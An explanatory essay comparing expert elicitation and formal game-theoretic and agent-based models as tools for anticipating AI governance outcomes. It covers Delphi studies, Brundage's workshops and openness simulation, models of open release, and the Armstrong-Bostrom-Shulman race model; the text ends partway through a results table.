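# Formal models and expert elicitation as ways to anticipate AI governance outcomes

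## What expert elicitation and formal models do

AI governance consists of the rules, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Expert elicitation and formal models are two ways to anticipate its outcomes that go beyond ordinary commentary. Expert elicitation is the systematic collection of comparable judgements from people who know a field. A formal model describes actors, their choices and the consequences precisely enough that anyone can calculate its conclusions. Suppose two rivals, such as the United States and China or two leading AI companies, agree to slow the development of more capable systems so that safety work can keep up. The two methods offer different ways to assess whether the rivals would keep the agreement.

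A researcher could put this question to a panel of perhaps thirty arms control negotiators, AI engineers, specialists in Chinese and American politics, and former weapons inspectors. Each would estimate the probability that both sides are still complying after two years, and give reasons. The researcher could then show everyone the spread of answers and let them revise their own. The result would be a range of probabilities and a set of considerations, such as whether one side could hide a large data centre or how a change of president would affect the deal.

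A modeller writes down what each side can do (keep the agreement or break it), what each gets in the four possible combinations, and what each can see of the other's conduct, then calculates what follows. The result is conditional, for example that neither side has a reason to cheat if cheating brings a given gain and inspectors catch it at a given rate. It doesn't include a probability that the agreement will hold unless somebody supplies the numbers. The expert panel does supply a probability, but nobody can trace it step by step back to its premises. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the methods as complementary.

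### Ways of asking experts

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines expert elicitation in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". The judgements often take the form of probability distributions. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. It is useful when a decision has to be made before the research can be done.

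The simplest form is the survey, in which many people answer the same questions once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. A sample that large shows how opinion varies across a field, but respondents cannot discuss what a question means, and nobody challenges a careless answer. Brundage calls surveys a very limited form of elicitation because, without that discussion, two people with quite different pictures of how AI develops may give figures that look comparable but are not.

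An interviewer can challenge an expert's answers. Morgan illustrates the technique with a colleague's drive to the airport. The interviewer first asks for the longest time it could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight after a drive that took an hour, so the maximum goes up to 65. The interviewer then asks for the shortest time, followed by the probability that the drive takes less than 60 minutes, more than 40, and so on until the answers trace a full curve. The interviewer asks for the best guess last because people who name one early tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

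Workshops bring experts together in one room for a day or two. They suit questions that nobody has yet framed properly, since participants can redefine the problem as they go. But participants' judgements become less independent, because people defer to a senior colleague or drift towards what the others seem to think. A Delphi study is designed to let experts exchange reasons without meeting. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, and the panellists may then revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. A traditional Delphi aims at a forecast or a consensus. The Policy Delphi, a variant that dates from 1970, instead maps where experts disagree on policy questions that have no single correct answer.

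*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance run in 2024. Of the 203 people invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, a total of 29 different experts. In the first round, panellists used five-point scales to rate how probable and how desirable statements about the future were. In the second, they answered questions about concrete policy options.

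The main result of the double rating was a gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. About 86% thought robust global instruments of AI governance by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, but 28% thought them likely or very likely. Another statement, closer to the slowdown question, was that governments would severely restrict ever larger and more capable models on safety grounds within a few years. Of the panel, 48% found this desirable and 46% rated it unlikely or very unlikely. The panel also put more weight on enforcement than on drafting. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes, 67% rated sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities "very important", a much larger share than for a technology-neutral definition of AI or for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems under relaxed rules).

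Each of the 22 respondents accounts for more than four percentage points, so only large gaps are meaningful. The panel included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second, which Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge may have increased its faith in formal regulation. They also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by admitting new participants to the second round and reporting the first round's results only in general terms. The study therefore shows a range of views but provides little evidence of how experts' views change when they see each other's reasons.

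*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study and stayed closer to the classic design. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI, and 214 of them completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, panellists distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and anonymous reasons for them.

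They did all this for two scenarios, one where companies and governments carry on as they are and one where organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk. In the first, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. One of these was "competitive dynamics", where developers or states race each other and so release unsafe systems. Its average probability of catastrophe was 16.6% in the first scenario and about 7% in the second.

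That fall matters for whether a slowdown would be worthwhile, but it is hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid suggesting numbers to the experts. As they acknowledge, different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One panellist could have had a treaty in mind and another a reporting requirement, and the 7% averages over both. The researchers also warn that small changes in the wording of the harm levels could move individual risks across the 10% line.

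### Where elicitation runs into trouble

For any proposed elicitation, Morgan asks whether anyone has predictive expertise on the topic, since a person can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it. Morgan's own elicitations covered questions such as how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, where well-tested theory constrains the answer. Predictive expertise is more doubtful when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Whether two governments honour a deal depends almost entirely on such behaviour, but parts of the question are easier to answer. Engineers may well be able to judge how often inspectors would notice a hidden data centre, even if no one can say with authority what a head of state would do in response.

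The shortage of track records is more general in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no one has a record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, so there is nothing to calibrate against. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists are specialists in AI risk without a record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their peers. Because 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America, it would be poorly suited to judging whether the Chinese government would keep its commitments.

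Answers also shift with the wording of the question, sometimes by decades. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% point was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest, among other possibilities, that the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that this changed their expectations.

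A subtler change also had a large effect. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half named probabilities for fixed years. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that decision.

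Other hazards listed in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on surveys in AI research and governance, include question order and respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. The paper also warns against questions that present benefits and risks as a simple trade-off. The same panel could easily give different numbers for "Would a rival cheat on a slowdown?" and "Would a slowdown hold?"

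Verbal estimates have problems too, because experts can mean very different probabilities by the same word. Morgan describes an exercise in which the executive committee of a scientific advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words that the agency planned to use in its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". The Policy Delphi's scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" has this weakness, while the 272-expert study avoided it by asking for percentages.

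Numerical estimates have a different problem, overconfidence. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. In almost every study, the ranges were too narrow and missed it much more often.

Elicitation also works poorly on questions that experts have never thought much about. As Brundage puts it, elicitation brings out knowledge that people already hold but haven't written down, and it is poor at creating new knowledge. An expert who meets a question for the first time will usually answer anyway, and the answer looks like all the others in the data. Saeri and colleagues found one such case. Their list included risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the harm scale covered only harm to people and human institutions. Comments showed that panellists did not know how to apply the scale to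 these risks, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts. Without the comments, the ratings would have looked like considered opinion. Most of the people a researcher might ask have probably not thought much about questions such as how much a slowdown would gain from inspections that catch only half of all violations.

After collecting the experts' judgements, researchers must decide whether to combine them. Morgan generally advises against it. If experts hold different theories of how the world works, the average may represent nobody's view. Combining does the most damage when the result feeds into a non-linear model, where doubling an input does not double the output. Suppose half a panel thinks inspectors would catch 10% of violations and the other half thinks 90%. The average is 50%, which no panellist believes, and an agreement that would collapse at 10% and hold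 at 90% may have a third outcome at 50%.

### What a formal model consists of

A model of the slowdown needs actors, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each actor values each outcome. It also needs an assumption about how actors choose. Game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions, usually assumes that each actor picks whatever serves it best, given what the others do. The model's parameters are the quantities it takes as given, such as the probability of detection or of a disaster.

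A model with two actors and two choices each fits into a small table. In each cell, the first letter is the payoff to the actor on the left and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Side keeps the agreement** | a, a | c, b |
| **Side breaks it** | b, c | d, d |

So *a* is the value of a slowdown that both sides honour, *b* the value of racing ahead while the other holds back, *c* the value of holding back while the other races ahead, and *d* the value of an open race. To predict the outcome, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. Such an outcome is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone.

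The outcome now depends on the order of the four values. If b > a > d > c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose b = 4, a = 3, d = 2 and c = 0. A side that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it too, so each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is the open race, where each gets 2, although both would get 3 if they kept to the slowdown.

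Swapping the values of *a* and *b* makes an honoured slowdown worth 4 and racing ahead alone worth 3. The payoffs then follow the order a > b ≥ d > c, which Brundage gives for a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each side's best reply is now to do what its rival does, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to keep the agreement and also for both to break it.

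Which of them comes about depends on trust, and the payoffs in the table can be used to calculate how much trust is needed. Let *p* be one side's estimate of the probability that its rival will keep the agreement. Keeping the agreement is then worth pa + (1 − p)c on average, and breaking it is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Keeping it is the better choice when *p* is greater than (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)), which is two-thirds with these numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the agreement is the better choice whatever the value of *p*.

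Deciding which game the rivals are playing again calls for expert judgement, but only to rank four outcomes. Specialists on the two governments can debate that ranking in a fairly disciplined way. Calculating the two-thirds figure requires numerical payoffs, which are much harder to defend. Both the ranking and the numbers depend on what the leaders themselves believe and want, even if outsiders think the leaders are mistaken.

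### What people use models for

Prediction is the most ambitious use. The prisoner's dilemma gives a definite forecast that the agreement will fail. The stag hunt does not, because it has two equilibria and the payoff table alone doesn't determine which will occur. Forecasts from larger models can be very sensitive to their parameters. Sarma and colleagues describe models that estimate when AI will match human abilities by comparing computing power with that of the brain. In these models, modest changes in one uncertain estimate move the predicted date by decades. The researchers also see a strength in the same models, which is that people have to state their assumptions, so others can examine them.

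That strength matters more for checking whether an argument is consistent. Suppose a commentator claims that a reckless race would be a disaster for winner and loser alike, and also that each side is bound to cheat because the winner takes everything. The second claim requires *b* to be larger than *a*. The first lowers *b*, since racing ahead alone ends in the same disaster. The commentator can make the claims consistent by adding that the leaders do not believe in the danger, but that is a new claim that needs its own evidence. This check involves no forecast and is worth doing even if every number in the table is invented.

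A model can also locate thresholds at which a conclusion changes. For example, suppose inspectors are added to the earlier prisoner's dilemma with b = 4, and a side that breaks the agreement alone is caught with probability *q* and loses 2 if caught. Cheating alone is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which falls below 3 once *q* passes one half. Above that point the game becomes a stag hunt, and an honoured slowdown is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile at first. With a detection rate of 75%, each side must be at least 80% confident in the other before keeping the agreement pays off, and with certain detection the figure drops to two-thirds. The model thus replaces the vague question of whether verification (checking that the other side complies) is good enough with a question about a specific detection rate. Few people could have guessed that threshold offhand, and engineers can help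 determine whether inspectors can reach it.

Because the numbers are uncertain, the last use is to explore many sets of assumptions. Sensitivity analysis means changing parameters or assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. A computer can run thousands of combinations and count how many the agreement survives. In Brundage's view, people are better at suggesting what causes what and which values are plausible, while computers are better at working out the implications. A result that holds across the whole plausible range deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single guess. However, the range still depends on somebody's judgement, and changing the parameters can't show the effect of a factor that everyone left out of the model.

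Exploration on this scale often uses agent-based models instead of game theory. In game theory, researchers look for exact solutions among a few actors who calculate their best choice. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors follow set rules, and researchers observe the overall result. For the slowdown, the simulation might contain forty companies of different sizes, each of which holds back as long as most of its direct competitors do. Such a model can include unequal resources, partial information and habit, which make equations unwieldy. However, researchers also have to choose more rules and parameters, and it can be hard to tell which of them produced the result.

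Evolutionary games also use a payoff table, but they assume that actors copy strategies that have done well rather than calculate. Suppose a large number of companies meet in random pairs, with the stag hunt payoffs from above (a = 4, b = 3, d = 2, c = 0), and let *x* be the share that keep the agreement. Those who keep it earn 4x on average, and those who break it earn x + 2. If more than two-thirds keep it at the start, keeping it earns more, and the practice spreads to everyone through copying. If fewer do, it dies out. The threshold is the same two-thirds as before, but it now refers to the share of companies already keeping the agreement when the copying begins, rather than one side's confidence in its rival.

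## Brundage's workshops and openness simulation, 2017 to 2019

Miles Brundage tried several of these methods on AI governance while he was a doctoral student at Arizona State University, working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 he ran two workshops with experts, and he also worked on a simulation of how AI developers share their research. His dissertation, which his committee approved in April 2018 and which is dated December 2019, describes all three. The workshops produced usable results but the simulation never did, and its failure helps show what a model needs from experts.

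### The comparison with energy policy

Brundage complained that people made confident claims about the future of AI without a common method. Some extrapolated from faster hardware, some relied on surveys, and some refused to look beyond the next few years. Few built on one another's work. AI researchers' expectations also differed widely, though they tended to assume their colleagues agreed with them.

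Brundage cited energy policy as a field that does this better. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration gathers and analyses data on energy prices and volumes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects expert views by a set procedure and reports the uncertainty that remains. People still disagree about nuclear power and carbon prices, but they can discuss the same scenarios and see which assumption divides them. AI had no such body. Brundage argued that progress on climate change would be harder without good analysis, not that analysis had solved the problem. The comparison somewhat favours energy policy, since governments had treated energy as a priority for decades and had collected data on it.

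Brundage argued that AI needed the same discipline by listing developments that people in the field had failed to foresee. A 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks once, in passing, and they dominated the field within about a decade. Writers on AI governance paid little attention to China until shortly before he wrote. He wanted people to consider such possibilities early enough to prepare for them, and wasn't asking for exact predictions.

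Brundage combined expert elicitation, formal modelling and scenario planning because each seemed to provide something the others lacked. In scenario planning, a group works out a few contrasting futures in detail, which can turn up considerations that nobody has yet thought through.

### The workshop on malicious use

Brundage organised the February 2017 workshop, "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence", with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The year before, they had asked experts which topic most deserved a meeting. The experts chose misuse of AI over international cooperation and other subjects because they thought it important and knew of little useful work on it. About three dozen people took part, from cybersecurity, machine learning, counterterrorism, AI safety and autonomous weapons.

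On the first day, speakers covered subjects from terrorists' use of drones to automated cybercrime, and small groups discussed which risks were worth worrying about. One speaker discussed the inputs to AI progress (talent, hardware, data and software) and asked where a society worried about misuse could exert control. The second day was about countermeasures. The organisers surveyed participants on which of the measures raised in discussion were useful and which were tractable.

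It made sense to ask about both, because a participant might think that limits on publishing research would reduce misuse but that no one could get researchers to accept them. Brundage reports near-unanimity on some measures and deep controversy over others but gives no tallies, so readers cannot judge how strong the agreement was. The answers helped shape *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that appeared a year later. Dozens of other experts read drafts, and their comments showed that the recommendations about openness would be the controversial ones.

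The group predicted the broad categories of misuse fairly well. It expected people to use AI to fabricate media, and the report warned about machine-written text. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and warned that people could use it for large-scale disinformation. Brundage helped write the warning. OpenAI and its partners later found that the model's output could deceive readers.

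The group missed some of the uses that made deepfakes notorious. Shortly before the report came out, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and others soon applied the technique to people who were not famous. No one at the workshop had considered its use for revenge porn. They could have foreseen it, since a blogger had described something broadly similar in 2015 and, as Brundage notes, the adult industry often adopts new technology quickly. Brundage asks which areas of expertise such exercises have neglected. Online abuse is not among the fields he lists for the workshop, but specialists in online abuse did contribute to the decisions about releasing GPT-2.

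Participants seldom disagreed about whether a given misuse was plausible within five years. Brundage cautions that this agreement may reflect either real knowledge or a general feeling, after several years of rapid progress, that almost anything could happen soon. Only later events can show which explanation is right.

### Nine answers on openness

In June 2017, Brundage and Lauren Keeler, an experienced scenario planner, brought 11 people together for a workshop in Oxford. The group sorted possible futures by whether AI developers compete or cooperate and by how far governments treat AI as a security matter. Nine participants completed a 37-question survey both before and after the workshop.

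Brundage wrote down his hypotheses in advance. He expected the discussion to make participants less sure of their predictions, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 out of 100 before the workshop to 58.59 after it. He also planned to compare the workshop with a modelling exercise. He guessed that the workshop would yield more policy ideas, and the modelling more ideas for empirical research and more confidence in expected futures. He couldn't make this comparison because the modelling side of the project ended up without the same survey questions.

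The survey's clearest result concerned openness, meaning that researchers spread ideas and results widely soon after developing them. Eight of the nine respondents called the AI field of the time mostly open, and the ninth called it completely open. They differed on how open the field should be around the time that machines can do most tasks better and more cheaply than human workers: two said completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed.

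Brundage hypothesizes that AI experts agree about the field's present norms and disagree about its future. Nine respondents are too few to establish this, and he chose most of them because they were involved in such discussions and were nearby. They did not fully agree about the present either. Five thought that AI capabilities were highly concentrated, three saw an even mixture, and one thought they were mostly distributed.

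The split over how open the field should be is also hard to interpret, because two people with the same values could give opposite answers if one pictured hostile states racing each other and the other pictured a calm scientific community. The scale was also flawed because openness can mean several different things.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques or goals without being equally open about all of them. Bostrom expects openness about safety techniques and goals to be beneficial. He worries more about the long-run effects of openness about source code and science, which could narrow the gap between competitors just as very advanced AI arrives. A developer with only a slim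 lead may lose the race if it takes time for safety measures. A respondent who agreed with Bostrom could not have expressed both views in one answer on a five-point scale.

Bostrom also considers whether openness speeds up research, and finds arguments on both sides. Ideas that anyone can use spread faster, and fewer researchers duplicate each other's work. But a company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for them. It would still have some reasons, such as attracting researchers who want to publish, or building the skill needed to use other people's results, which economists call absorptive capacity. One cannot determine in an essay which effect is larger, but Brundage hoped that a simulation would at least show what the answer depends on.

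### The simulation of openness

Brundage built an agent-based model in Mesa, a Python package, with David Kristoffersson, who did much of the programming. Each agent is an AI developer with a capability level and a preference, a single number that could represent something like malice or concern for safety. Capability was also a single number at first. After rereading earlier work such as Bostrom's, they divided it into fixed capability, such as money for hardware or staff skill, and shareable capability, such as an algorithm or a body of code.

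Each run starts by assigning capabilities to the developers. These might follow a normal distribution, with most developers near the average, or a power law, with a few very capable developers and many much weaker ones. Developers then share with everyone, with selected others or with nobody, and a sharing rule determines what each recipient gains. Between rounds of sharing, new research raises capabilities along a linear, exponential or S-shaped curve. At the end, the program measures inequality among the developers with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all have the same capability, towards 1, when one has everything. For two developers, it is the difference between their capabilities divided by twice their total.

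The sharing rule caused the most trouble. Brundage gives the example of two developers, A and B, with capabilities of 10 and 20, who share everything. He calls the sum, 30, a naive answer, because having somebody's code does not provide the hardware or staff to use it. Under the "Leader" rule, everyone rises to the highest level that anyone shares. Under "All", everyone rises to the sum. A third rule lets each developer gain some part of what the others share. The last row of the table assumes half for illustration, a figure that does not come from Brundage.

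| Sharing rule | A | B | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.17 |
| "Leader" | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| "All" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Each absorbs half of the other's | 20 | 25 | 45 | 0.06 |

All three rules reduce inequality, so openness does well by that measure whichever rule is right. But the Gini coefficient is zero under both "Leader" and "All", even though total capability in the world differs by half between them. A's capability doubles under one rule and triples under the other, which would matter if A were malicious. Brundage recognised that the Gini coefficient was only one possible measure. He also looked at the highest, lowest and average capability, and at how capability and preferences lined up.

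The choice of rule matters far more over several rounds. If A and B apply "All" again to their new levels, they go from 30 each to 60 and then to 120 without doing any research. Under "Leader" they would stay at 20 forever. The rule can therefore affect the results more than the growth curve does, and an explosion in capability may come only from the rule's arithmetic. Brundage reports that capabilities in his runs often skyrocketed, or failed to, as the factors interacted, and that many results were implausible on their face.

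Coding errors made matters worse. One error added what a developer had shared with the group back to its own total. In the example, A would then have 40, its own 10 plus the common pool of 30, and B would have 50. These numbers don't look obviously wrong, and such a mistake would be even harder to spot with dozens of agents and several rounds.

The two builders never got the model to the point where they could publish conclusions from it. Brundage mainly blames the number of parameters. Two starting distributions, three sharing rules and three growth curves already give 18 versions of the model before anyone has chosen any numbers. He tried some sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't help much when a large part of the range gives nonsense and there are no data to exclude that part.

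Brundage still considered the attempt useful. He had looked for a model of openness in another technical field to adapt and found none, and as far as he knew, no one had written about several of the questions he had to settle, such as how shared capabilities combine. Similar questions arose in 2019 over GPT-2, when OpenAI had to judge how much different groups could do with a published model. Brundage and his colleagues analyzed those groups separately because their skills and motives differed so much. He concluded more broadly that it is much easier to list the ways in which the future might vary than to say where the world is likely to end up on each of them.

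### What complementarity meant in practice

Brundage had planned to use the simulation's results in the scenario planning, but the model was never good enough. His dissertation therefore proposes combining the methods in later work. Experts would supply questions and plausible values for the models, the models would be used to work out the consequences, and scenarios would test the experts' beliefs by presenting them with possible futures. He also suggested checking the experts' forecasts later, partly to find out who was good at forecasting.

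His division of labour, in which people propose causes and plausible ranges and computers calculate what follows, explains quite well what went wrong. The calculations worked, apart from the bugs, but people could not do their part because nobody knew how much of a competitor's published work a typical developer absorbs. The June survey might have been a chance to ask, but its questions were mostly about values and general expectations, and only the one about how concentrated capabilities were had much bearing on the model's inputs.

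The argument that the methods complement each other is sound, but the evidence for it is rather thin. The dissertation never uses the output of an elicitation as the input of a model, or the reverse. Brundage's other modelling effort, on whether competition between states over AI is a stag hunt, went better, but it needed only a ranking of outcomes.

### Later models of open release

Since 2025, several groups have built formal models of how AI models are released. They have mostly avoided Brundage's difficulty by including fewer actors and solving for their best choices. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) treats opening a model as an irreversible step that a firm can take now or later. The firm earns fees from users while the model stays closed. A better free alternative lowers those fees, so the firm gives up less by opening its model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*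 (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a regulator's definition of "open source" affects what developers release. The definition matters in practice because the EU's AI Act grants exemptions to open-source models.

Jamison and Yu (2026) had data, which Brundage lacked. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, they estimated their model from records on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so they explain the decision to open mainly by longer-term considerations. They work backwards from what developers did and assume that developers had good economic reasons for doing it.

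Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) come closest to Brundage's question in *Why Open Source?*, which presents what they believe is the first model of the AI race in which players explicitly choose between open and closed source. A developer's position is the sum of its baseline, what it learns from others who open their source, and, if it opens its own, a gain from outside contributors and reputation. Its payoff is its position minus its best rival's.

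An example with invented gains illustrates this for Brundage's two developers. Suppose A starts at 10 and B at 20, and A's opening adds 3 to A and 1 to B. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8, so A opens. If B's opening then added 3 to B and 6 to A, B's lead would fall from 8 to 5, so B stays closed. A opening while B stays closed is a Nash equilibrium, which fits the conclusion that developers who are behind have more reason to open.

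The starting positions, however, do not affect that calculation. Each developer only compares what it gains with what it gives away, and A opens because the leader is assumed to learn little from it. Mladenovic and colleagues make the same assumption about stragglers and call it reasonable. With three or more developers, position matters in its own right, since a straggler loses nothing by helping other stragglers as long as they stay behind the leader. The researchers warn that the exact conditions for an equilibrium are highly sensitive to every parameter. They also settle the sharing problem by assuming that gains from different developers add up.

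*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also uses elicitation. It models when a lab should release an AI system that can find flaws in software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can even derive one from the published patch. In each round, a side's chance of completing a step depends on the AI system it is using. The defender benefits from getting the new system first, but not from getting it at the same time as the attacker, which can leave the defender worse off. The lab weighs the benefit of giving the defender early access against the drawbacks of delay.

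The probabilities come from a Delphi procedure in which language models replace human experts. Early release to defenders remained the best policy across the whole range of uncertainty in the language models' answers. Brundage never managed to link elicitation to a formal model in this way. However, language models trained on much the same text may share blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

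*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops a more consequential assumption, that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release. In its model, well-equipped attackers may steal the model or find a comparable one elsewhere after a random amount of time. If attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years to deploy their protection, a one-year head start has about an 11% chance of succeeding, and extending it indefinitely barely raises that chance. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

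Withholding a model can also delay defenders longer than attackers. In Commey's baseline, attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still be without one, so release would help defenders more if the model were equally useful to both. It would help casual wrongdoers most, because they have hardly any other way to get such a system. Whether release is a good idea depends on how much harm these casual wrongdoers do.

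Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. That share falls to 8% when Commey narrows the input ranges and rises to 32% when he widens them. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Security specialists could estimate both, which would narrow the ranges.

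## The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Before Brundage began his work, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had mathematically modelled Bostrom's concern that a developer with a slim lead will neglect safety. The model has several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and several later models of AI competition build on it. Oddly, a race in this model can become more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own strength and each other's.

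### The set-up

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

Once a team has won the race, only its safety level, *s*, matters. With probability *s* the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster for everyone. The winner values success at 1, and every team values a disaster at 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, and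 the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

The parameter µ measures how large the differences in capability are compared with the one point a team gains by going from full safety to none. If µ is below 1, any team can overtake any fully careful rival by dropping its precautions. The examples below use µ = 1.5. Two randomly chosen teams are then more than a point apart only about 11% of the time, so in the other 89% of pairings the weaker team could still overtake a fully careful rival. As µ grows, dropping precautions matters less relative to capability, and the risk of disaster falls in every version of the model.

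### The equilibrium without information

In the simplest version, teams know neither their rivals' capability nor their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. They therefore couldn't tell how capable those resources made them.

All teams are then in the same position, so one can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

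The cut adds ε to the team's score. The team's capability is spread evenly over a range of length µ, whatever the strongest rival's capability is, so the extra score turns a loss into a win in ε/µ of cases. A win is worth *s* and a loss to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each such case gains the team *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × *es*/µ.

In the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, the cut also reduces by ε the chance that its AI works, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

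At the equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal:

*es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, this formula gives 1 or more. Safety can't exceed 1, so every team chooses full safety and there is no risk. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With µ = 1.5 and two teams at enmity 1, *s* is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the risk is 25%. If enmity falls to 0.5, *en* is 1, which is less than 1.5, and the risk disappears. With five teams at enmity 1, *s* drops to 0.3 and the risk is 70%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same.

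### Private and public information

Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at enmity 1, this is half the team's capability, so a team with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.15. It expects to win only one race in five, so it loses little by taking risks. A team with capability 1.2 expects to win four in five and chooses 0.6. It still doesn't choose full safety, because a careless rival could then overtake it.

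The most capable team always wins in this version. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the winner's average capability is 1.0, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. With five teams, the winner's average capability is 1.25, but each team's safety is a fifth of its capability, so the winner's average safety is 0.25 and the risk is 75%.

Under public information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the runner-up's is 0.9 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and its score is also 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth about 0.3 to it. If it loses, it gets half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. But if the leader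 had chosen a safety level of 0.7, its score would have been 0.5. The runner-up could then have won with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing.

The table gives the risk of disaster in the three versions for µ = 1.5, rounded to whole percentages.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
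| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
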